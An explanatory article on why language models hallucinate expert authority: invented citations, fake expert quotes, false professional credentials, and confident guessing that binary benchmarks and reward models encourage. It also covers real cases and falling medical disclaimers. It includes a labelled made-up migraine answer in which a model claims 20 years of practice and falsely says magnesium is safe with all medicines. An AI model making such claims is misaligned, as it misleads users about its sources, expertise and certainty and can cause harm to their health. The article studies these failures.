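# Hallucinated expert authority in language models: causes, classification, detection and reduction

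## What hallucinated expert authority is

A hallucination is output that a language model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported. Language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They write fluently on almost any subject, whether or not what they write is true. Hallucinated expert authority is a hallucination that seems to come from an expert or to have expert support. For example, a model may recommend a dose in the voice of a hospital consultant, cite a clinical trial that nobody ran, quote a professor who does not exist, or mention its own years in practice.

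### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An answer of three hundred words takes several hundred steps, none of which requires looking anything up. If the assistant has a search tool, the tool adds the pages it retrieves to the text, but the model still writes the answer one token at a time.

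The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large collection of text and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token a little better. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Given the opening of a medical article, it will continue the article and include references, because medical articles have references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that any such collection contains errors and half-truths, and argue that pretraining would lead to errors even if the collection contained none.

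Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers give the model examples of good answers, collect ratings of its output from people or other models, and reward the kinds of answer that score well. They often aim to reduce hallucination at this stage. Post-training also gives the assistant its manner, which in most products is that of a helpful professional.

In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave a title about boosting and online algorithms and the year 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title and placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005, while Llama gave a third title and placed it at MIT in 2007. All three had the title and the year wrong. But each answer included a title from the right field, a well-known university and a believable date, so a reader who did not already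 know the correct answer could not have identified the false parts from the text alone.

### Four forms of borrowed authority

The simplest form is an unsupported claim in an expert's tone, without a named person or study but sometimes with a phrase such as "doctors recommend". According to the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), errors were easy to spot in older n-gram models, which predicted words from short runs of preceding words and often wrote nonsense. By contrast, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that current models are fluent by default, and that a wrong answer without any sign of doubt gives the reader no cue to check it.

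An invented source is a study, judgment, book or web page that does not exist. Most readers don't look up sources, and for them an invented reference is worse than no reference, because a citation normally implies that somebody consulted the work cited. A misgrounded citation refers to a real source that does not support the claim attached to it.

Models also invent experts, with titles and institutions that make their claims seem credible. In other cases, they invent quotations from real experts. These quotations seem credible because of the expert's reputation, and they can harm the expert.

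In the last form, the model claims a qualification for itself, as in "speaking as a cardiologist". No language model has a medical licence, patients or a career, so the claim is false even if the model's medical answers are accurate, and no search is needed to establish that. Such a claim is not hallucinated authority when it is part of fiction or role-play that the user asked for and recognises as such.

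### Three real cases

Over about two months in the spring of 2026, a website called News-USA Today quoted five nonexistent experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights organisation. EFF tried the contacts on the site and got no answer. Then, on 9 June, the site quoted a nonexistent EFF executive director. AI's role is unconfirmed. In its statement, EFF said it suspected the site of "hallucinating or fabricating" EFF staff, and objected to false identities "whether or not they're using AI".

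The cause of an earlier set of fake quotations is better established. In September 2025, EFF reported that another site, WinBuzzer, had attributed quotations to two real EFF staff members and linked to writings that neither had produced. WinBuzzer's founder admitted that the quotations were fake and blamed the AI tools he used for research and citations.

In the English case, a senior prosecutor cited an invented source. She was writing up the Crown Prosecution Service's (CPS) decision to continue prosecuting a child, and she referred three times to a 2024 authority called *R v J*. English courts commonly reduce names to initials to protect children, so the citation looks unremarkable. The judges found that "this decision does not exist" (Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*). The prosecutor said in a witness statement that she had meant *R v JTB*, a 2009 House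 of Lords decision. The child's lawyers answered that the propositions she drew from *R v J* were not in *R v JTB* either.

The High Court called the matter unsatisfactory but held that it made no difference to the outcome. That depended on whether the legal principles in the record were wrong, and the child's own counsel accepted that several of them were uncontroversial. The court did not explain how the citation got there, so AI's role, if any, is unknown. A person can also misremember a case name, and that kind of error is not a hallucination in the sense used for language models, even if it looks similar. It is natural to suspect AI, though, because the CPS had been in a similar position in July 2026 over an extradition appeal. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that the CPS accepted that generative AI may have been the immediate source of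 the error in that appeal, and named human failure to verify the authorities as the operative cause.

AI's role is clearest in the third case. *The Future of Truth*, a book by Steven Rosenbaum about AI and truth, appeared in May 2026. Within days a newspaper report, The New York Times' *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, identified more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotations in the sections its reporters had reviewed. They went wrong in several ways:

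- The technology journalist Kara Swisher "never said" the lines about AI models that the book gave her.
- The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett told the newspaper that two quotations attributed to one of her books were not in it and were also wrong.
- A quotation from Meredith Broussard, a professor at New York University, was genuine, but she had said it in a radio interview and not in the book cited.
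- A passage attributed to the philosopher Lee McIntyre joined a phrase that was his to one that he had never, to his knowledge, used. He found the ideas "concordant with my work" all the same.

Rosenbaum acknowledged "improperly attributed or synthetic quotes" and said that he had used ChatGPT and Claude in research, writing and editing. The newspaper did not trace particular quotations to either tool. By October the count of faulty quotations had reached 26. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) gives his account of how the false quotations got through five editorial rounds. He says the early hallucinations were crude and easy to catch, with dead links and false document numbers, but some of those that read cleanly survived. He also writes that AI "fixed" some quotations during editing, which would mean that some of the false quotations began as real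 ones.

None of these cases includes a model claiming a qualification for itself. That happens mostly in conversation, where the text is presented as the model's own and has no human byline.

### An invented example

Suppose somebody asks an assistant how to prevent migraine attacks and receives the following answer. The answer is made up for illustration, including the doctor, the institute and the trial, but *Cephalalgia* is a real journal of headache medicine.

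1. I have treated migraine for 20 years.
2. To prevent attacks, take 400 mg of magnesium a day.
3. The authority on this treatment is Dr Helena Marsh of the Oslo Headache Institute.
4. Her 2019 trial in *Cephalalgia* found 43% fewer attacks.
5. Experts agree that it is safe with every other medicine.

Each line is a claim, the smallest statement in an answer that a reader can check on its own. Claim 1 states a qualification that no model can have. Claim 3 cites an invented expert, and claim 4 cites an invented source with a percentage precise enough to suggest that somebody measured it. Claims 2 and 5 are verdicts in an expert's tone, and they differ a good deal in how well the medical evidence supports them.

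Claim 2 is close to ordinary advice. In a 2012 guideline, the American Academy of Neurology and the American Headache Society rated magnesium "probably effective" for preventing migraine. The Academy later retired the guideline because of safety concerns about butterbur, another remedy it covered. The Office of Dietary Supplements at the US National Institutes of Health cautions that patients should take magnesium for migraine only under a clinician's supervision, because typical doses exceed 350 mg a day, the adult upper limit for supplemental magnesium. The invented answer lacks this caution.

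Claim 5 is false. The same office warns that magnesium can reduce the absorption of tetracycline and quinolone antibiotics and of bisphosphonates, which treat osteoporosis. Patients have to take these drugs some hours apart from magnesium. A reader who trusted claim 5 might unknowingly make their antibiotics less effective.

The magnesium advice also shows that a claim can be broadly true and still unsupported. A claim is supported when it comes with a source from which a reader could conclude that it is true. Good sources on magnesium exist, but the answer instead cites Marsh and her trial, from which nobody can conclude anything. The uncontroversial principles that the English prosecutor attributed to *R v J* were unsupported in the same way, as were the ideas that McIntyre recognised as close to his own. In such cases the authority is hallucinated, and correcting it may leave the advice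 unchanged. The reader has still lost something, because an answer that cites an imaginary trial looks the same whether its advice is good or bad.

### Disputed definitions and rival names

Researchers disagree on whether a true but unsupported statement is a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues use the word for plausible falsehoods, which would exclude the magnesium advice if it is true. They also mention a common alternative, which defines a hallucination as output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. Work on summaries and other tasks with a supplied text has a separate category for such statements, "factual hallucinations", meaning content that a reader could not infer from the source but that is correct according to outside knowledge. *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a benchmark of Persian idioms and proverbs, adopts this category from earlier studies. The broad definition is more useful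 for borrowed authority, because the imaginary trial's conclusion would pass a narrow test of truth if it happened to be right.

Kim and colleagues want a stricter definition, "confident incorrectness", which excludes any answer that expresses uncertainty. They examined papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 said hallucination should be kept separate from expressed uncertainty. Four said their own work had done so. A published hallucination rate may therefore include answers in which the model expressed uncertainty.

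The word "hallucination" comes from psychiatry, where it means a vivid perception without an external stimulus. A language model writing about a trial is not perceiving anything, and some clinicians and researchers prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false accounts that fill gaps in memory without intent to deceive. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that a more accurate metaphor would improve understanding of the technology. *Confabulation* (2024) adds that the term does not suggest sensory experience or consciousness and is more considerate of people with mental illness. The same paper concedes that the term is still an analogy with a human patient.

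The term "confabulation" has not added much precision either, because two technical uses of it nearly contradict each other. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* defines confabulations as claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. Its example is a question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, which a model sometimes answers correctly and sometimes incorrectly under identical instructions. Kim and colleagues reserve "confabulation" for errors that no rephrasing or change of settings corrects. They would call a wrong answer about sotorasib a "semantic illusion", because the model can also produce the right one.

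A third name is "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, which the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied to ChatGPT's output in 2024. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* sets their view beside Frankfurt's text. Frankfurt's bullshitter differs from a liar in that he misrepresents what he is up to, and what he says need not be false. On this view, the magnesium advice and the warranty of safety in claim 5 have the same defect, though one is roughly right and the other could hurt somebody. A reply, *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?*, objects that Frankfurt's concept describes an agent, which a language model is not, and says the danger is AI that "simulates expertise without logical grounding". This is a strong objection to the word, which implies a speaker with something to hide, but it doesn't refute the observation that a model produces its true and false sentences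 by the same process.

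## Why pretraining produces plausible false statements

Kalai and colleagues prove that a well-trained base model generates falsehoods wherever it cannot tell true statements from false ones, even if its training text contains no errors. They also set a lower limit on how often this happens. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, condenses the argument.

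The proof compares producing valid statements with recognising them. Producing them is harder, because a model that generates only valid statements has in effect already sorted the valid candidates from the rest. Researchers have studied for decades why classifiers make mistakes, and the proof shows that the same reasons apply to text generation.

### From generating to classifying

Kalai and colleagues consider only plausible strings, which leaves out gibberish. They divide these into a set V of valid strings, such as true statements and "I don't know", and a set E of errors, which for hallucination means strings with at least one plausible falsehood. The training text follows a probability distribution p that gives E zero probability. The trained model is a second distribution, q, over the same strings, and its error rate is the total probability that q gives to E.

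"Why Language Models Hallucinate" defines a classification task called Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier labels strings as valid or as errors. Half of the test strings are valid strings drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are errors chosen uniformly at random.

Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task, because it assigns a probability to every string. The rule labels a string valid if q gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and labels it an error otherwise. The cut-off is the probability each error would have if the model produced only errors, all equally often. The misclassification rate is the share of test strings that this rule labels wrongly.

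Corollary 1 of the 2025 paper holds for any base model and any error-free training distribution:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ, is the absolute difference between q(A), how often the model produces strings in A, and p(A), how often those strings occur in the training distribution, where A is the set of strings with probability above the cut-off.

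The factor of 2 comes from the two ways in which the rule can go wrong:

- **An error above the cut-off.** The |E| errors share half of the test, so a single one adds 1/(2|E|) to the misclassification rate. But the model produces that string with a probability above 1/|E|, which adds more than twice as much to the error rate.
- **Valid strings below the cut-off.** Suppose these make up a share b of the training distribution. They add b/2 to the misclassification rate. If δ is zero, the model also puts a share b of its output below the cut-off. Valid strings can absorb at most |V|/|E| of that, because there are at most |V| of them and each gets no more than 1/|E|. The rest lands on errors.

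Adding the two cases gives the formula, with δ covering any mismatch in the second.

### A birthday missing from the training text

Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn.

If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, the model has no basis for preferring any date. Ignoring leap years, there are 365 plausible statements about the birthday, of which one is valid and 364 are errors, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cut-off of 1/364, so the rule labels every date an error. It misclassifies only the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 1/2. No string lies above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The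 model's actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text helps less than one might expect. Suppose 40% of the answers to such a question are "I don't know", and the model reproduces this share exactly and spreads the other 60% over the 365 dates. The misclassification rate falls to 30%. There are now two valid strings, so the bound is 60% − 2/364, or about 59.5%, and the actual error rate is 59.8%. The model has learned how often other people abstain, and that rate has little to do with which facts are missing from its own training data.

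### Facts that appear only once

Turning this into an overall rate requires an estimate of how much a training collection leaves out. Alan Turing found a way to estimate such gaps, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The chance that the next item drawn will be new is roughly the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. Kalai and Vempala (2023) first applied this estimate to hallucination in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and the 2025 paper derives a similar bound from Is-It-Valid that also accounts for prompts and abstentions.

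The bound concerns arbitrary facts, those that no rule or pattern predicts. Let s be the share of training examples that state a fact found in no other example, and N the number of examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any one question. If 20% of birthday statements are one-offs, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The "about" depends on the size of the collection. For a million birthday statements, the third term is about 0.12 and the guaranteed error rate is only 8%, even with δ at zero. For 100 million it is 18%.

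The quantity s is a share of statements, not of people. If a collection contains ten birthday statements, eight about Einstein and one each about two strangers, then s is 20%, although two of the three people appear only once. A model's errors need not concern the facts it has seen once. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) constructs a calibrated model that memorises every fact it has seen, including those seen once, and guesses evenly among the possible answers for the rest. All of its errors concern facts it has never seen, and the facts seen once only indicate how many of these there are. Its error rate is close to s, so nobody could prove a much higher limit for calibrated models in general.

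### Why pretraining keeps δ small

The two bounds may not constrain a model with a large δ, so the argument depends on pretraining keeping δ small. δ is a weak measure of miscalibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. For a language model, δ checks whether probabilities match frequencies at only one threshold. An auditor could estimate δ by comparing the share of training samples above that threshold with the share of the model's own outputs above it.

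Pretraining minimises a loss, the average of −log q(x) over the training text. If we multiply the probability of every string above the cut-off (the set A) by a factor k and then rescale all probabilities to add up to 1, the loss changes at a rate of q(A) − p(A) at k = 1. The absolute value of this rate is δ. If δ is not zero, moving k slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum. This assumes the model is flexible enough to make such an adjustment, which is a mild assumption for a network with billions of parameters.

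OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 showed that the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala caution that their theorem concerns a different kind of calibration, that of generated text. Calibration also doesn't require knowledge. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is calibrated, and so is a model that assigns every string the same probability.

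In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested how the once-seen share, calibration and hallucination are related. They trained bigram models, which choose each item based on the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. As the share of once-seen records rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. This smaller rise is consistent with the bound, which subtracts miscalibration, because miscalibration also rose.

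They also deliberately miscalibrated models. They fine-tuned T5-Small, a small transformer, on invented biographies and repeated 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage. Hallucination fell by roughly 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination and early repetition reduced it by 8–10%. The theorem does not predict that difference, because a lower limit permits a miscalibrated model to hallucinate less but does not guarantee it. All of these models were tiny by 2026 standards, and the transformers learned the facts in fine-tuning, not pretraining, so the results are better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular hallucination rate in a commercial model.

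### References and credentials

Kalai and colleagues did not test whether their theorem explains borrowed authority, so applying it to the invented migraine answer is an inference. Citations follow a regular form, and medical writing contains so many sentences with a doctor's title, an institute, a journal, a year and a percentage that a base model learns to produce them as reliably as it learns spelling. But which researcher ran which trial, and what it found, is arbitrary, since nothing in the name Helena Marsh makes 43% a more likely result than 31%. Plausible citations also far outnumber real ones, so |V|/|E| is close to zero. A model that has learned the form but not the facts would likely produce well-formed citations to trials that never took place.

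The once-seen bound is a poor explanation for invented references, however, because even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on a CV, an institutional page and several indexes. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical reason why a model must invent titles of articles or books. They suggest that limited capacity may be a cause, because the parameters that store titles must also store much else. The 2026 version similarly attributes the problem to a poor model, and notes that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles built from the same training data.

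Letter counting is a clearer case of a poor model. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. It processes the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, so most of the letters do not have their own token. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. No fact was missing from the training text. The general bound also covers such errors, because it depends only on how often the classifier fails, not on why. The bound therefore explains how a model can invent references but does not give a rate. The once-seen bound may be more relevant to errors about what a paper found or which claim it supports, if those details recur less often than titles do. That is a guess, and testing it would require counting how often the details and titles appear in a training collection.

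Imitation of human authors explains the migraine answer's claim "I have treated migraine for 20 years" better than the theorem does. The sentence is true when a neurologist writes it, so error-free training text could contain many like it, but it is false when an assistant produces it. Kalai and colleagues judge validity from the prompt and response alone, and they list errors that depend on outside context as a limitation.

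The last claim, that magnesium is safe with every other medicine, is close to a yes-or-no question. With one right and one wrong answer, |V|/|E| equals 1 and the bound drops to zero or below. Kalai and colleagues prove separately that when exactly one of two possible answers is right, the error rate is at least the lowest misclassification rate that any model of the same family could reach. Their example is the trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two. The pronoun that determines whether "was completely out of" should continue with "her mind" or "his mind" is too far back for the model to use, so it is wrong at least half the time.

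### Why a useful model cannot just repeat its training text

A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, and neither does one that only copies documents from an error-free collection. Both are consistent with the theorem because they have a large δ. The copying model outputs only strings it has seen, while the training distribution also includes strings absent from the sample. Its δ is the probability of those missing strings, which is large enough that the bound no longer requires any errors.

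Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define innovation as the probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. They prove that innovation leads to hallucination with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated. If the training data contains no errors, a model that never goes beyond it cannot hallucinate. They conclude that more training data cannot by itself eliminate hallucination in a model that innovates.

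The result depends on two restrictive assumptions. Every unseen statement must be equally likely to be true, given the training data, and a fact is defined as anything the source of the training text could contain. Under that definition, a correct sum that never appears in the source would count as a hallucination. The result therefore applies well to facts such as birthdays, but not to anything a model could work out from what it has learned.

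Another line of theory studies what a generator loses by avoiding errors. It began with a 2024 paper by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, who analysed a game in which a generator sees more and more examples from an unknown language (a set of valid strings) and has to produce new ones. They showed that the generator can eventually stop making errors for any countable list of candidate languages. But their algorithm keeps to a narrow part of the language, a problem called mode collapse. Later work found that for many classes of languages, a generator that goes beyond its examples must either produce some invalid strings or miss some of the valid ones.

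Work from 2026 makes the trade-off more precise:

- *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) adds a requirement to cover the language in good time. Error-free generation then becomes impossible in many cases, and occasional hallucination makes breadth possible again.
- Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, prove that some collections of languages are out of reach for a generator that must eventually stop making errors, but within reach for one that may go on making them, even if the share of errors shrinks to zero. These collections are uncountable, so they are larger than those in the original result.
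- *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) describes the two extremes. Memorising the examples avoids hallucination but gives no breadth, and producing every possible string gives full breadth with no protection against errors.

These theorems explain why developers cannot simply restrict a model to sentences it has seen. A patient who describes an unusual combination of symptoms, for example, needs an answer that nobody has written before. However, the theorems are about idealised games and cannot be used to calculate a chatbot's error rate.

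### Is hallucination inevitable?

*Hallucination is Inevitable*, a much-cited 2024 paper, applies a diagonal argument from computability theory to every language model a computer can run. The proof lists all possible models and defines the truth so that the correct answer to question n differs from the answers of the first n models. Every model is then wrong on infinitely many questions, whatever data and methods its developers used to train it.

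The theorem's weakness is that this truth is constructed only to make the models fail. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and prove a stronger version, but they deny that it explains practical failures. An infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability, for example if all of them are longer than anything a user would type. They prove that the probability of hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero, given enough good data and a suitable training method. But because they assume nothing about the structure of language or truth, a model cannot fill gaps by generalising, and the data would have to cover nearly every question that people are likely to ask. Kalai and Vempala's bound is consistent with this, since it goes to zero as the share of unseen facts does.

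*Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) rejects the statistical account and blames the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. It cites the computability theorem, but that theorem applies to every computable model, so it cannot show that one design is at fault. Kalai and colleagues' proof does not depend on the design either. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) takes a more moderate position. It treats hallucination as a by-product of generalisation, because a model that extends what it has learned to new cases will sometimes extend it wrongly. The paper adds that "I don't know" should not simply count as a wrong answer, and much of the dispute depends on how that response is counted.

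Kalai and colleagues count abstention as a valid response, so they hold that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a program that uses a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is a badly calibrated predictor of text. In a talk on the paper, coauthor Santosh Vempala said that post-training could in principle bring the rate "all the way down to zero". In practice, developers post-train models under tests that mostly score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

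## Why assistants guess confidently instead of saying they do not know

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for any other response. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits what it doesn't know. Developers compare and advertise their models by these scores, which gives them a reason to build models that answer every question. The confident tone seems to come instead from how people, and software trained on their judgments, rate answers.

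### The incentive to guess

Kalai and colleagues call a grader binary if it gives every response either 0 or 1 and every abstention 0. They prove that under binary grading, abstaining never gives the highest expected score, however uncertain the model is. The number of plausible responses is finite and some response must be acceptable, so at least one guess has some chance of scoring 1. For example, a random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point, while an abstention has none. A search tool doesn't change this, because guessing still has the higher expected score when the search finds nothing.

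Binary grading also favours specific answers. A model asked for a birthday can earn the point with "September 30" but usually not with "sometime in autumn", even if that is true. Kalai and colleagues compare this to students bluffing in a written exam. The 43% in the invented migraine answer resembles such a bluff, because a grader could mark it right but could hardly do the same for "somewhat fewer attacks".

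"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines how ten influential benchmarks treated "I don't know" as of June 2025. Eight came from two curated leaderboards. The other two were SWE-bench, which tests software repair, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 hard questions from dozens of fields. Nine of the ten gave no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a judge model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Its rubric gives 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, so an honest abstention may score below a reply that contains hallucinations. Ten benchmarks are a small sample, and there are exceptions outside it, such as a well-known test of social bias that includes many questions to which "I don't know" is the correct answer. But the ten include several that OpenAI and Google were using to present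 their new models.

In a plain-language summary of the paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini (newer) | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini above the newer model. Yet when o4-mini gave an answer, it was right about 24% of the time, compared with about 46% for the newer model.

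The comparison also shows that developers can resist the incentive, since OpenAI released the newer model despite its lower accuracy. Kalai and colleagues concede that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. They claim that developers optimise models for these tests, but they did not run an experiment that changed only the grading.

Right-or-wrong marks encourage confident guessing more directly if developers use them as the reward in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model gives answer A a 60% chance of being correct and answer B a 40% chance, and chooses between them at those rates. It will earn an average of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points per question, compared with 0.60 if it always chooses A. Training for a higher score therefore pushes the probability of choosing A towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

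This may help explain why GPT-4 became less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. It can't be the whole explanation, because much of the reward in GPT-4's training came from human preferences.

### Raters mark down doubt

Because people cannot rate every answer a model produces in training, developers collect human choices between pairs of answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The assistant can therefore pick up any bias the raters have about style.

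Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) provide early evidence in *Relying on the Unreliable*, a study of models from 2023 and before. They compared three versions of GPT-3: the base model, one trained on example answers, and one trained with human feedback. The first two expressed doubt more often than certainty, and the third did the opposite. The researchers also used an open-source reward model to score replies to questions about capital cities. Each reply consisted only of an opening such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" scored 0.82, and hedged ones scored −1.86.

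The human choices behind that reward model were much less lopsided. Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic expressions were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the raters were biased against doubt but did not favor certainty. However, people and models hedge more when they know less, so differences this small could arise because the hedged texts were worse in other ways.

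Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models the same answer with and without the opening "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", so that only the wording changed. A reward model should score a plain correct answer highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a plain wrong one. All five generally scored plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer was hedged, they scored it above a wrong one an average of 22.6 percentage points less often.

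One of the five reward models, Skywork-Llama-8B, led a major reward-model leaderboard at the time. On a broad knowledge test, it scored a hedged correct answer above a plain wrong one only 46.3% of the time, which is worse than chance. On primary-school mathematics, it did so only 26.5% of the time. The penalty for hedging depended little on how well the model could judge the question. On knowledge questions that it got wrong itself, it still scored the plain version of the correct answer above the hedged version 98.6% of the time.

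The problem has not obviously improved since 2023. The oldest of the five reward models, which Zhou and colleagues had also tested, had the smallest penalty, 9.4 points. The four newer ones lost between 22.6 and 30.6 points, but they also had more accuracy to lose, because the old model performed close to chance on many questions.

Fein and colleagues removed nearly all of the penalty by subtracting a single direction from the reward model's internal activity, with little effect on its general accuracy. This suggests that the penalty is a fairly simple reaction to hedging phrases. They did not train an assistant with these reward models, so they did not measure how much of the bias it would pick up. Large commercial developers also keep their reward models private.

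A preference for long, detailed answers is harder to establish. When Fein and colleagues padded correct solutions to mathematics problems with extra explanation, the oldest reward model scored them above wrong solutions 83.7% of the time, up from 49.5% for the concise versions. Newer models did worse when the solutions were padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias towards length, and apparently overcorrected.

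### Readers take a plain statement as a confident one

An assistant can sound authoritative without using emphatic language. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capitals, along with the opening words of an AI's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening was emphatic, and about as often when it was plain, such as "The answer is". When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. Training that removes hedges therefore makes an assistant seem confident, even if it adds no emphatic words.

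In a longer game with feedback after each round, misplaced confidence had a lasting effect. Among the first 20 questions, one group saw five confident wrong answers, and another saw five correct answers with needless hedges. The AI then expressed confidence appropriately for the remaining 30 questions. In rounds where the AI expressed confidence appropriately, the first group made the right decision 86% of the time and the second 98%.

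Hedges can help people reject an AI's errors if they appear in the right places. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment that added hedges to exactly the turns on which an AI partner was wrong. People's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. When the AI's own uncertainty determined where the hedges went, 13 of the 42 hedged turns were correct. Acceptance of the hedged errors fell from 57% to 41%, which was not statistically significant. Raters' dislike of hedging therefore has some basis, since a model that hedges its correct answers is tiresome and not much safer.

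### The decline of medical disclaimers

A hedge, such as "I'm not sure about the dose", expresses doubt about one answer, while a disclaimer, such as "I am an AI and not qualified to give medical advice", describes the speaker and would be true even if every answer were right. The disclaimer is also the direct opposite of the migraine answer's claim, "I have treated migraine for 20 years".

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often models include medical disclaimers. They collected 500 medical questions based on common internet searches and asked 17 models released between 2022 and 2025 each question three times. A reply counted as having a disclaimer only if it explicitly said that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one, so advice to see a doctor did not count.

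The share of replies with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 included none. The decline is clear, but the 2022 figure comes from only one model, and developers differed a great deal. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, included disclaimers in 57.2% of its replies, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, from a year later, did so in only 2.1%.

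Disclaimers were less common on some of the topics where errors are most dangerous. Across all models, they appeared in 14.1% of replies about symptoms and treatment and 12.6% of replies about mental health, but in only 4.8% of replies about emergencies. The rate was lowest, at 2.5%, for questions about medication safety and drug interactions. The false claim that magnesium is safe with every other medicine would be an answer to such a question.

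Sharma and colleagues also asked models to interpret 1,500 medical images, and report that disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The second figure is hard to reconcile with their results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which included disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image. A plain average over the four models from 2025 would be about 10%, which would still be a decline, but a smaller one.

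More accurate models gave fewer disclaimers when responding to images (a correlation of −0.64). Sharma and colleagues argue that even an accurate model cannot replace professional advice, and that people may overestimate its authority without a disclaimer. They couldn't determine why disclaimers declined, because developers do not publish how they train this behaviour. They also tested the models through APIs, so their data would not include warnings added by consumer apps.

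### How a familiar name suppresses a refusal

Training rewards explain why a model might learn to guess, but not what happens inside it when it does. Anthropic researchers studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025). They broke the model's internal activity into features, patterns that tend to occur with a recognisable concept, and traced how some features strengthen or suppress others as the model chooses the next word.

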